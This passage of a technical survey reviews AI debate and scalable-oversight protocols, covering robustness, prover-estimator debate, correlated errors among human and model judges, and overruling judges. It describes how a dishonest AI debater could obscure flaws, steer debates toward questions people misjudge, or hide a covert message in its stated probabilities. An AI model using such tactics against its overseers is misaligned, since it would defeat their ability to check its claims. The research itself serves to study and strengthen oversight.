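Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the computation to be ε-robust. This means that, on every input, changing any fraction of the oracle's answers up to ε doesn't change the output. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether each of 900 studies favours a drug, and outputs 1 if more than 450 do. If 600 do, reversing the output takes 150 changed answers, a sixth of the total. Checking that all clauses of a contract are in order isn't robust, because a single changed answer can make a good contract fail the check.

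The condition must hold for every input, so even a majority count meets it only if close results never occur. With 451 favourable studies, one changed answer would be enough to change the result.

Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as the 2023 paper defends the Lipschitz condition, but robustness is the stricter requirement. If M asks a thousand questions but uses only one of the answers, K is 1, yet changing a thousandth of the answers can reverse the output. Conversely, an ε-robust machine with fixed answers has a K of at most about 1/ε, because if each answer changes with probability s, the probability that more than a fraction ε of them change is at most s/ε.

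Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as asking several people each question. This helps against errors that are spread evenly, but ε-robustness allows all the changes to fall on one clause. Suppose M puts each of 1,000 clauses to 145 people, of whom 70% answer correctly. Changing about 29 answers on one clause reverses its majority and therefore the verdict on the contract. That is one answer in 5,000, so V would need thousands of answers, more than there are clauses. One of the paper's open problems is to develop a theory of which tasks redundancy can make robust.

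When a computation is robust, V can rely on spot checks. In the drug example, A writes down all 900 questions with their answers, and V asks people 26 of the questions, picked at random. If at least 150 of A's answers are wrong, the chance that V's sample includes none of them is less than 1%. If fewer are wrong, M's output is still correct.

V must also make sure that the listed answers really lead M to output 1, and that M would really ask the listed questions. V has to do this without reading the whole list or running M. Chen and colleagues solve the problem in stages:

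1. A and V carry out an *interactive proof of proximity*. This is a method for checking a property of a long string by reading only a few positions, and it guarantees only that the string is close to one with the property. Robustness makes that good enough. If the true list leads M to output 0, then so does every list close to it.
2. Such proofs assume that V can read the string from a reliable copy. Here A holds the list and could make up entries on demand. V therefore asks A for the entries it wants to read and checks the answers with people. A then has to prove that M would ask those questions. If the questions depend only on the input, a classical interactive proof is enough, because working them out doesn't involve the oracle.
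3. If later questions depend on earlier answers, there may be many slightly wrong lists of early answers, each leading to different later questions, and A could switch between them to suit V's requests. To prevent this, A sends a *checksum* of each level of questions and answers at the start. No two lists that are close to the true one have the same checksum, so A has to settle on one list before it learns which entries V will read. A and V then work backwards through the levels, with one proof of proximity for each, until they reach the questions that depend only on the input.

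To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 2^(−σ), V needs on the order of σ/ε human answers if the questions depend only on the input. If the questions come in d levels, each depending on the ones before, V needs about σd/ε answers.

A third protocol needs on the order of 1/ε answers, however many levels there are. A commits to its list with a hash tree, a short fingerprint that lets A reveal individual entries later but not change them. A then proves that the committed list makes M output 1, and V has people check 2/ε entries at random. The protocol is secure only against provers that can't break the hash function. The proof allows an error of 1/2 per run, so V needs seven runs to bring it below 1%.

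These counts don't depend on the number of questions M asks, as long as ε and d stay the same. But in the first two protocols, part of the verifier's computing time grows in proportion to ε times the number of questions. A machine that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 1%, so V can use the lower figure, which cuts this part of the computing time to a tenth but requires ten times as many human answers.

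With one prover, V is protected from false claims even if the prover is dishonest, and needs an honest prover only to accept true ones. That answers the main objection to debate, but only for robust computations. For a contract or a mathematical proof, where one step can decide the result, V still needs a B that finds the bad step. Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in practice, and they call for research into which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

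### Flaws that nobody can find

Another drawback of the 2023 protocols is that A must write out every step of M. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. The original idea of debate required less of A. A splits a claim into a few subclaims, B picks one to dispute, A splits that one, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

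This runs into the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest A can split an easy question into hard subclaims, so that both debaters know one subclaim is false but neither can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a number N is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose that N is the product of two huge primes and A claims that N is prime. A divides the numbers up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but B can't tell which without starting to factor N, and a widely used encryption system is secure only if that is infeasible. If B guesses an interval at each of d levels, and A splits the chosen interval into ten each time, B has only a 1 in 10^d chance of ending at the false claim.

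In prover-estimator debate, B no longer has to find the flaw. Its only task is to estimate probabilities, and A has to show that they are wrong:

1. A answers the question, and B states the probability that the true answer is yes. A receives a small reward if a bit drawn with B's probability matches its answer.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims. Both sides have agreed on a rule for what the answers to the subclaims imply about the claim.
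3. A says whether B's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
4. B gives a joint probability distribution over all possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
5. A computer draws one combination from this distribution and applies the rule. If the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A named, A gains the difference and B loses it. If it differs in the other direction, A pays B.
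6. A picks a subclaim, and they repeat the procedure with that subclaim and B's probability for it. At the bottom, a person's answer takes the place of the drawn one.

The payoffs work like bets at odds that B sets. In the example of the prime number, B can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, even though all ten cannot be true together. If A bets that a certain claim is true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it breaks even on average. To profit, A would have to know more than B about where the factor is.

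An honest A can still win if B gives false probabilities. Suppose B gives a true claim a probability of only 20%. If B's later estimates move towards the truth, A gains from the inconsistency. If they don't, a person's answer at the bottom of the debate exposes the error. The stakes grow with every round, so this gain outweighs anything A lost earlier.

A dishonest B can escape. Suppose all ten of A's claims are true, and B again says that exactly one of them is false. B is completely wrong about the main claim, but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. After another such round, it is only one point off. The honest B did the same when A was lying about the prime number, so the payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

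The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are *ρ-stable*. That is, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most s, the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρs, even if the errors are coordinated in the worst way. When ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the studies favour a drug, ρ is 4, because reversing the result requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

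A needs a stable argument to get a true claim accepted, but an honest B can defeat a false claim, on average, even when A's argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore more prone to reject true claims than to accept false ones, and it will reject many true claims whose only known proofs are long chains of steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language such as Lean and use the protocol for the rest.

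Its guarantee is weaker than that of the 2023 protocols, where one honest strategy works against every opponent. Here, the theorem shows only that for each strategy of A, some B responds well to it. The solution concept is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then adapts. The theorem also bounds A's gains only on average over many questions, so A may still win with a false answer on a particular question.

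The proof builds B's strategy by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever A could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a suitable B of limited size exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds it. The bound on B's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so A can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

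The conditions on A are demanding too. To guarantee that A gives the right answer 95% of the time for ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem requires A to have a stable argument, and to be able to answer every subclaim in it, on all but about one question in 400,000.

### A random check at every level

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments, with a stronger guarantee. A splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each, and these answers must imply the claim under the agreed rule. If the argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, B points this out and A loses immediately. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the procedure on it. At the final subclaim, A wins if a person agrees with A's answer.

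To decide whether an argument is too sensitive, B gives each subclaim a weight. B makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of every set of errors that would reverse the result at 1 or more. The minimum sum is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ in prover-estimator debate.

In the earlier example of 900 studies, A says that 600 favour the drug. Reversing the majority takes at least 150 errors among those 600, so B gives each of them a weight of 1/150, for a total of 4. If A's claim about the majority is false, at least 150 of the 600 answers are false, so checking one of the 600 at random exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4. If A instead says that 50 out of 99 studies favour the drug, the sensitivity is 50, because a single error could reverse the result. B would have to check all 50, and A loses if the limit is below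 50.

When B draws subclaims in proportion to their weights, it moves from a false claim to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, it catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this probability is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs, each using one human answer, catch a false claim 99% of the time. By comparison, if A splits every claim into 99 parts, the full argument has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level.

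This holds for each question, not just on average, and B's strategy doesn't depend on A's. An honest A that can answer all the subclaims wins every run, whatever B does. But the count of 4,700 doesn't include the work people must do to agree that the answers to the subclaims settle the claim, for instance that a majority of published studies is good enough evidence.

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is *instance-optimal*. If every step of a given argument has sensitivity at least ρ, being right 99% of the time takes at least 0.98ρ^d answers from the oracle, or 1,004 in the example. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that the oracle is a black box. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works, or perhaps exploit the limits of A's computing power.

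The lower bound is consistent with the 2023 result that one human answer is enough for any computation with fixed answers, because the lower bound counts all the questions that V or B puts to the oracle, while the 2023 result counts only V's. Here too, B could use its own predictions in place of some human answers. It could rehearse the debate with them several thousand times against a copy of A, then lead the real debate straight to a false claim. V would need only one human answer, provided that A gives the same answers as in the rehearsal.

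In the published protocol, B needs no knowledge of the subject. It solves an optimisation problem and draws at random, which an ordinary computer program could do for V, so V could use just one AI system for stable arguments. A second is worth having if it can find false subclaims more often than a random draw would.

### How much the verifier has to read

V needs time to read as well as to get human answers. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits V must read from the input and the debaters' messages, and call the smallest sufficient number the *debate query complexity*. Their model has no oracle for human judgement, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and V doesn't use randomness.

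If the computation is a circuit (a network of simple logic gates), V needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. The debaters follow the simple protocol for fixed answers, with gates in place of steps. V reads the name of the disputed gate, then one bit each for A's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits.

The main theorem is that V can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Debate can decide the same class when V reads everything. In the proof, A writes out how V would have evaluated the original debate, B points to an error, and V checks that one place. V can't do much better than log n, because if V reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, the decision can depend on at most 2^k different bits. If the answer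 depends on every bit of the input, 2^k must be at least n, so k must be at least log₂ n.

This is the same logarithm as in V's running time in the 2023 protocols, and it doesn't affect how many people V should ask about the disputed step.

### Checking without seeing the data

Chiesa and colleagues prove a limit on debate with an oracle, but it concerns privacy. They ask whether V can check a claim without learning the confidential data behind it. For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, but shouldn't see the medical records that a physician has to judge.

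They prove that some computations with a random oracle don't allow this, even if V may run for as long as the computation itself. Suppose A claims to have a molecule that passes a long series of laboratory tests, but wants to keep its structure secret. A dishonest A can pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as if it had passed. V can detect this only by requesting a test on that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

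A second prover doesn't help keep the secret from V. If both provers know the secret, the dishonest prover can send it to V. If only the honest prover knows it, the same argument shows that the debate can't always keep it from the opponent and V. Debate can still reach the correct verdict.

To avoid this problem, Chiesa and colleagues propose that the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. A can then prove that it has signed answers that lead M to output 1, without revealing them. This works for every computation and needs neither an honest opponent nor robustness, so they also present it as a new approach to scalable oversight. But a human oracle, such as a physician, still has to answer every question that M asks, because an AI system can predict the answers but can't forge the signatures. If the physician's answers vary, A could also repeat a question until it gets the signed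 answer it wants.

### What each protocol assumes

The table omits constants and minor factors. The conditions on the provers are those required for the guarantees on true and false claims combined.

| Protocol | Oracle | Condition on the computation | Condition on the provers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2023, fixed answers | fixed | none | an honest debater that can run M | at most 1 |
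| Debate of 2023, random answers | stochastic | K-Lipschitz | an honest debater that can run M and predict percentages | K² |
| Chen and colleagues, questions depend only on the input | fixed | ε-robust | one prover with any amount of power | σ/ε |
| The same, d levels of questions | fixed | ε-robust | one prover with any amount of power | σd/ε |
| The same, with a hash tree | fixed | ε-robust | one prover that can't break the hash function | 1/ε |
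| The same, polynomial oracle | fixed, low-degree | none | one prover that can't break the cryptography | 1 query, whose answer depends on all the others |
| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | fixed | ρ-stable argument with d levels | A can answer all subclaims, B adapts to A | 1 per debate, ρ^d debates for a useful training signal |
| Li and colleagues | fixed | ρ-stable argument with d levels | A can answer all subclaims, B draws at random | 1 per run, ρ^d log n runs |
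| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) | none | moderate use of memory | an honest debater with unlimited power | none, but V reads log n bits |
| Chiesa and colleagues, signed answers | fixed, signs its answers | none | one prover that can't break the cryptography | one for each question M asks |

Only the protocol of Theorem 6.2, in the second row, treats the oracle as stochastic. The probabilities in prover-estimator debate represent B's uncertainty about fixed answers.

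If people's answers vary, the protocols for fixed oracles can fail badly as written. Suppose each rater gives the majority's answer 90% of the time. In the spot check of 26 studies, an honest A passes only if all 26 raters agree with its list, which happens about 6% of the time. In the example with five levels, rater errors make an honest A lose one run in ten, while being dishonest may add only one loss in 1,024 runs.

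V can repair both protocols by taking majority votes, as long as no question divides people too evenly. With 13 raters per study, the spot check takes 338 answers and almost never rejects an honest list. The five-level protocol needs 21 raters per run, or about 99,000 answers in all, to keep the chance of rejecting an honest A below 1%.

All of these protocols also assume that an honest prover knows how the judge will answer. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and study debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts, one question at a time. They find that in some cases the best deterministic learner makes only m mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make on the order of m × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer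 after each question, k wrong answers cause only about k additional mistakes when k is large.

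## What happens when people are wrong in the same direction?

Suppose the judges in two groups each answer 60% of questions correctly on average. In the first group, 60% of the judges get each question right. In the second, all the judges give the same answers, and 60% of those answers are right. A developer who compares one judge's answers with the correct ones will find the same accuracy in both groups. But a majority vote of 133 judges is right 99% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second, the same as a single judge.

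The developer could tell the two groups apart by putting each question to two judges. In the first group, two judges agree 52% of the time (both are right 36% of the time and both wrong 16%), while in the second they always agree. But the developer still wouldn't know which of the unanimous answers are wrong.

### Accuracy below one half

If only 40% of people answer a question correctly, collecting more answers makes the wrong verdict more likely. With 133 answers, the majority is wrong 99% of the time, and stopping early by Wald's rule doesn't help. Nobody can detect the error from the answers, because they look just like the answers to a question that 60% of people get right.

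As the number of judges grows, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches the share of questions on which most people are right. That share can be lower than the accuracy of a single judge. If people are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, one judge is right 70% of the time, but the majority vote of a very large group is right only 50% of the time.

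Stochastic debate reproduces what M would conclude from people's answers, even when those answers are wrong. In the caffeine meta-analysis, suppose a third of the students in one study dropped out before the exam. This ruins the study, but only 30% of raters recognise it as a clear flaw. An honest A must still state a probability of 30%, because if A states 90% on the grounds that the flaw is real, B objects and wins. The flawed study therefore stays in the analysis with probability 70%. If M takes a majority vote of many raters, the study almost always stays in.

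Repeating the debate doesn't help either. Each debate uses new answers, but they come from the same mistaken population.

Whoever writes M can sometimes avoid the problem. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving notes that if people are systematically wrong, M has to use different questions. Here, the question could be how many students dropped out, and M could exclude any study that lost more than a fifth of them. But whoever writes M must know in advance where people go wrong.

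### What correlated answers are worth

Statisticians describe shared errors with a correlation. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of one score and r the correlation between the scores of any two judges. The variance of the average of n scores is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For m independent scores it would be v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

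which is the effective sample size of the n answers. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.1, ten answers are worth 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2, while even a million are worth less than 10.

The stochastic oracle's answers are independent by definition for each fixed question, but r describes what happens across questions, so it can still be above 0. If one judge gets a randomly chosen question wrong, the question is probably hard, so a second judge is more likely to get it wrong too. When answers to each question are independent, r is the variance of people's accuracy from question to question, divided by v. It is 0 in the first group of judges and 1 in the second, where any number of judges is no better than one.

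A positive correlation is therefore compatible with the stochastic oracle, but not with an answer advantage that is the same for every question. It also doesn't tell us whether repetition will help. In all four of the following groups, a single judge is right 60% of the time:

| People's accuracy | r | Most independent answers the group can be worth | Accuracy of a very large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
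| 60% on every question | 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 70% on 80% of questions, 20% on the rest | 1/6 | 6 | 80% |
| 87% on 36% of questions, 45% on the rest | 1/6 | 6 | 36% |
| 100% on 60% of questions, 0% on the rest | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The two middle groups have the same average accuracy and the same correlation, but asking more people raises accuracy to 80% in one and lowers it to 36% in the other. The correlation measures how much accuracy varies between questions, while the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the share of questions where individual accuracy is above one half.

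### How often judges share their errors

Researchers have measured these correlations in people and in language models. The results for models matter because developers often use a model in place of human raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such a model learns human judgement from a limited number of samples, which is another reason to expect a flawed oracle.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that level, a crowd of any size is worth at most about three to ten independent forecasters. In the same study, three language models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

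In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked people and models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping two groups, such as men and women. Prejudices about these groups can push many people towards the same mistake. They measured shared errors with Yule's Q, which is 0 when two judges' errors are independent and 1 when one judge is never wrong without the other. The average Q was 0.39 for pairs of people and 0.86 for pairs of models. If every person had the average accuracy of 55%, a Q of 0.39 would correspond to a correlation (r) of about 0.2. Combining people's ratings raised their accuracy from 55% to 61%.

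*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) examines where people's errors come from. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. In the study's statistical model, differences between items accounted for six times as much variance in errors as differences between annotators. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, although the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. The annotators rarely thought their own labels on these items were mistakes. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in this task reflects stable differences in interpretation, which would not average out if one asked the same people again.

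The errors of language models overlap more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items of a similar kind. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, while the best single model reached 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

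Stronger models haven't solved the problem of shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 for a panel of older, weaker models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

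*SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product data. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for a model already in use.

| Judges | Number | r | Worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
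| Models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Models with various prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Models as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

These figures don't predict how accurate a panel will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 but reached 93.3%. The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had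 the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that got it wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average.

The most reassuring measurements of human judgement can't show how often the majority is wrong. Kohli also estimated what panels of ten people would be worth, using data in which 100 annotators had labelled every item, and got 4.0 to 5.8. But the study counted the most common human label as correct, so if most annotators made the same mistake, the minority who got the item right counted as wrong. A large enough human panel would therefore score close to 100% by definition. Chew and colleagues also used a consensus label as their standard. Studies of this kind can still show that people disagree more on some questions than on others. The headline study avoids the problem because the researchers had altered the headlines themselves and knew the answers.

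### Letting one debater overrule the judges

In their list of open problems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. They suggest two versions, one where the errors fall on a random subset of questions and one where they fall on any subset of limited size, including the worst possible one. The second is much harder to handle because a dishonest debater can look for questions that people get wrong and steer the debate towards them.

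Irving proposed a partial answer to the second version in May 2025. He starts from a machine that would give safe results if people made no errors, or only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, under some distribution μ. Nobody has to know in advance which questions those are. He adds a rule to the debate that lets B mark a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human answer to any marked question with an answer of its choice.

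This helps in the earlier example, where the machine outputs 1 if more than 450 of 900 studies favour a drug. Let μ give equal weight to the 900 questions and let ε be 5%, so B may overrule up to 45 answers. Suppose only 440 studies really favour the drug, but people misread 20 others as favourable. The count would then be 460, and the machine would wrongly output 1. An honest B marks those 20 questions and corrects the answers, which brings the count back to 440.

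A dishonest B can use the same power against a true claim. If 600 studies favour the drug, people may miss 45 of them and B may reverse another 45, leaving 510, so A still wins. If 530 studies favour it, the same errors leave 440, and A loses although the claim is true. Irving shows that, with debaters of unlimited power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that still holds after a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. People's own errors add to B's changes, so A can be sure of winning a true claim only if its argument still holds with about twice that fraction changed.

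The rule therefore protects against false claims but also rejects true ones that have little margin, much as the protocols for robust computations do. The contract check has no margin, so B can defeat every good contract by marking a single clause.

In the original stochastic debate, B only had to predict people's answers. Here an honest B must also recognise which of those answers are mistakes, and V never checks B's corrections.

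### The distribution and the snapshot

μ could be the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up asking. The choice is crucial because the two may be very different. People might misjudge only 1% of ordinary legal questions, while debates end almost entirely on strange questions from that 1%. Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe.

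B's rule has the same difficulty. If μ is the ordinary distribution, B's allowance might cover every question the debate asks, and then A could never get a true claim accepted. If μ comes from the debates, the allowance does restrict B, but the developers must show that people are rarely wrong on those strange questions. They can run the debaters to find out which questions they ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

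A practical problem is that B's set of marked questions is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of B, called Cliff, and use it to decide which questions count as marked:

1. After the debaters receive the main question, take a snapshot of B and call it Cliff.
2. Draw questions from μ and ask Cliff about each one, to check that it doesn't mark too many. Reset Cliff to the snapshot every time.
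3. Let A and B debate. When the debate reaches a question for the oracle, ask Cliff whether it is marked. If it is, B may set the answer.

Because of the resets, Cliff can't change its policy as the debate develops. The second step needs computing time but no human answers, since it only involves finding which questions Cliff would mark. But Cliff must work out in advance which human errors could matter anywhere in the debate, which may be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually would be easier, but it has the problem of overlapping questions mentioned earlier. Irving is also unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

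### Can anyone measure the fraction?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. Dai objected that many of the questions we would want to ask have no known correct answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied with two suggestions. The first is to get better answers to some questions by putting more effort into them, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and to estimate ε from how often ordinary raters disagree with the experts. This also requires knowing μ, which he admits is hard. The second, which he concedes "isn't amazing", is to choose ε by what the system can tolerate. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly.

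The first suggestion can only find errors that more expertise or effort would correct. If experts share a mistake with everyone else, the comparison counts it as correct, just as a consensus label does. The second suggestion gives as much protection as the task allows, but that may not be enough. For example, a system might tolerate an ε of 2% while people are wrong on 5% of questions.

Dai also worried that few arguments would survive B's interventions. He imagined replacing the human oracle with one that reveals whether a given computer program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so B can overrule every useful answer. A then wins only if it can prove its claim without the oracle. B could likewise overrule every useful answer about a contract if μ covered all legal questions, because questions about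 the contract's thousand clauses would be a negligible part of the total. Dai assumed that B chooses what to mark after seeing the main question, as it does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply did not address this second objection.

### A person who checks and can miss things

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats the person as a verifier who tries to detect errors and sometimes fails. A claim is true or false whatever people think, whereas in the 2023 model human answers define what is correct. The only AI system is a language model that argues for its own claim.

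In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the discussion, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. One failed check leads to rejection. The question is how many passed checks justify acceptance, and the answer depends on two numbers:

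- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If at least one of J requirements fails, a random pick finds it with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.

A false claim then passes a round with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q). The organizer starts an evidence score at 1, multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check, and accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of accepting a false claim.

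When the claim is false, each round is like a bet that is fair at best. It multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the average score never rises above 1. Because the score is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds however the model adapts its replies. The rounds don't have to be independent, as long as q and c hold however the discussion has gone so far.

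For true claims, the guarantee also depends on a third number, a, the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what a check requires. If a claim must pass k checks to be accepted, a true claim is accepted with probability at least (a × c)^k, provided the person has time for k rounds. More checks catch more false claims but also give a true one more chances to fail.

These conditions are severe in the schedule example. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks, well over the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allow. The guaranteed chance that a schedule without conflicts passes is then 0.9 to the power of 332, or practically zero, even if the model always answers adequately. To guarantee that such a schedule passes 90% of the time, the organizer could get at most about one check in 2,800 wrong. Random checks are also a poor choice for such a short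 list. Checking all 100 requirements twice would take 200 comparisons and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

The method works better when a single check has a good chance of exposing any error. To verify a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far less arithmetic than computing the product. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so q is 1/2. In the paper's example, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Someone computing the whole product by hand could miss an error 6.2% of the time, because a long calculation leaves more room for slips. Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, the human error rates behind these figures.

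Systematic errors affect c, which must hold for every check the organizer might draw and every reply the model might give, including accurate replies laid out so that people misread them. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate is no evidence for such a bound. Suppose organizers misread every comparison that involves two time zones, which is one in ten, and get the rest right. Their average accuracy is 90%, yet a schedule whose only conflict is of that kind passes every check. The correct value of c is therefore 0, which means a passed check adds no evidence and the protocol would never accept anything. A tool that converts the times would solve the problem, but somebody would have to notice it first.

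No one has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a language model as the verifier, but without the prescribed random checks or the evidence score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, a small model accepted 32% of a larger model's false first answers and only 25% of its true ones. They suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

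The guarantees also require a claim that is either true or false, and Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements. People can suitably be asked whether two sessions overlap, and the organizer's records could show that the majority is wrong. The fairness of a contract clause may not be a suitable question, and there are no similar records to check the majority's answer against.

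## What can a debater hide within the margin allowed for noise?

V lets A's stated probability differ from its own estimate by up to 1/(4d), because sampling error can separate the two even when A is honest. A dishonest A can exploit this margin. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, show that A can shift every probability it states by a tiny amount and still win about as often as before. The directions of the shifts can carry a message unrelated to the verdict.

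### A true claim with a hint attached

In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and A can show this. A also knows that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked about the cause. A can choose evidence of danger that also points to the people responsible for maintenance. V then correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, and also forms an idea of who is to blame.

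A's *task objective* is the probability that V accepts its claim. Its *latent objective* is whatever else it wants to achieve through the debate, here to reveal a hidden fact Q. Holland and colleagues measure this disclosure by the average amount the debate reduces uncertainty about Q, beyond what the question itself reveals (the mutual information between Q and what V sees). If Q is equally likely to be true or false, the uncertainty is one bit, so A can disclose at most one bit.

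Even an honest computation can reveal something of this kind. Suppose a program searches a long list by picking entries at random until it finds a marked one, and the list has three marked entries in one half and one in the other. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but 75% of the time the program returns one from the half with three, so a reader can guess which half that is. If the program can also choose which half to search more often, that choice can encode other information while every answer remains correct.

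Cryptographers call a message hidden in normal-looking communication a subliminal channel. Gustavus Simmons found such channels in digital signatures in 1984.

### Shifting every figure

Let Q be +1 if maintenance was neglected and −1 if it wasn't. At each step, A averages simulated answers as an honest debater would. It then adds a small amount Δ if Q is +1, or subtracts it if Q is −1, and states the result. The joint random number turns this figure into the next bit of the run as usual.

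If Δ is below 1/(16d) and B is honest, V accepts A's claim with almost the same probability that M outputs 1 (Theorem 1 of the paper). For an M that outputs 1 with probability 2/3, A's chance of winning is therefore between 65.4% and 68%.

Limiting the shift to 1/(16d) keeps A safe even if B objects. With enough simulated answers, A's estimate is within 1/(16d) of the truth, so the shifted estimate is within 1/(8d), the accuracy the original proof requires of an honest A.

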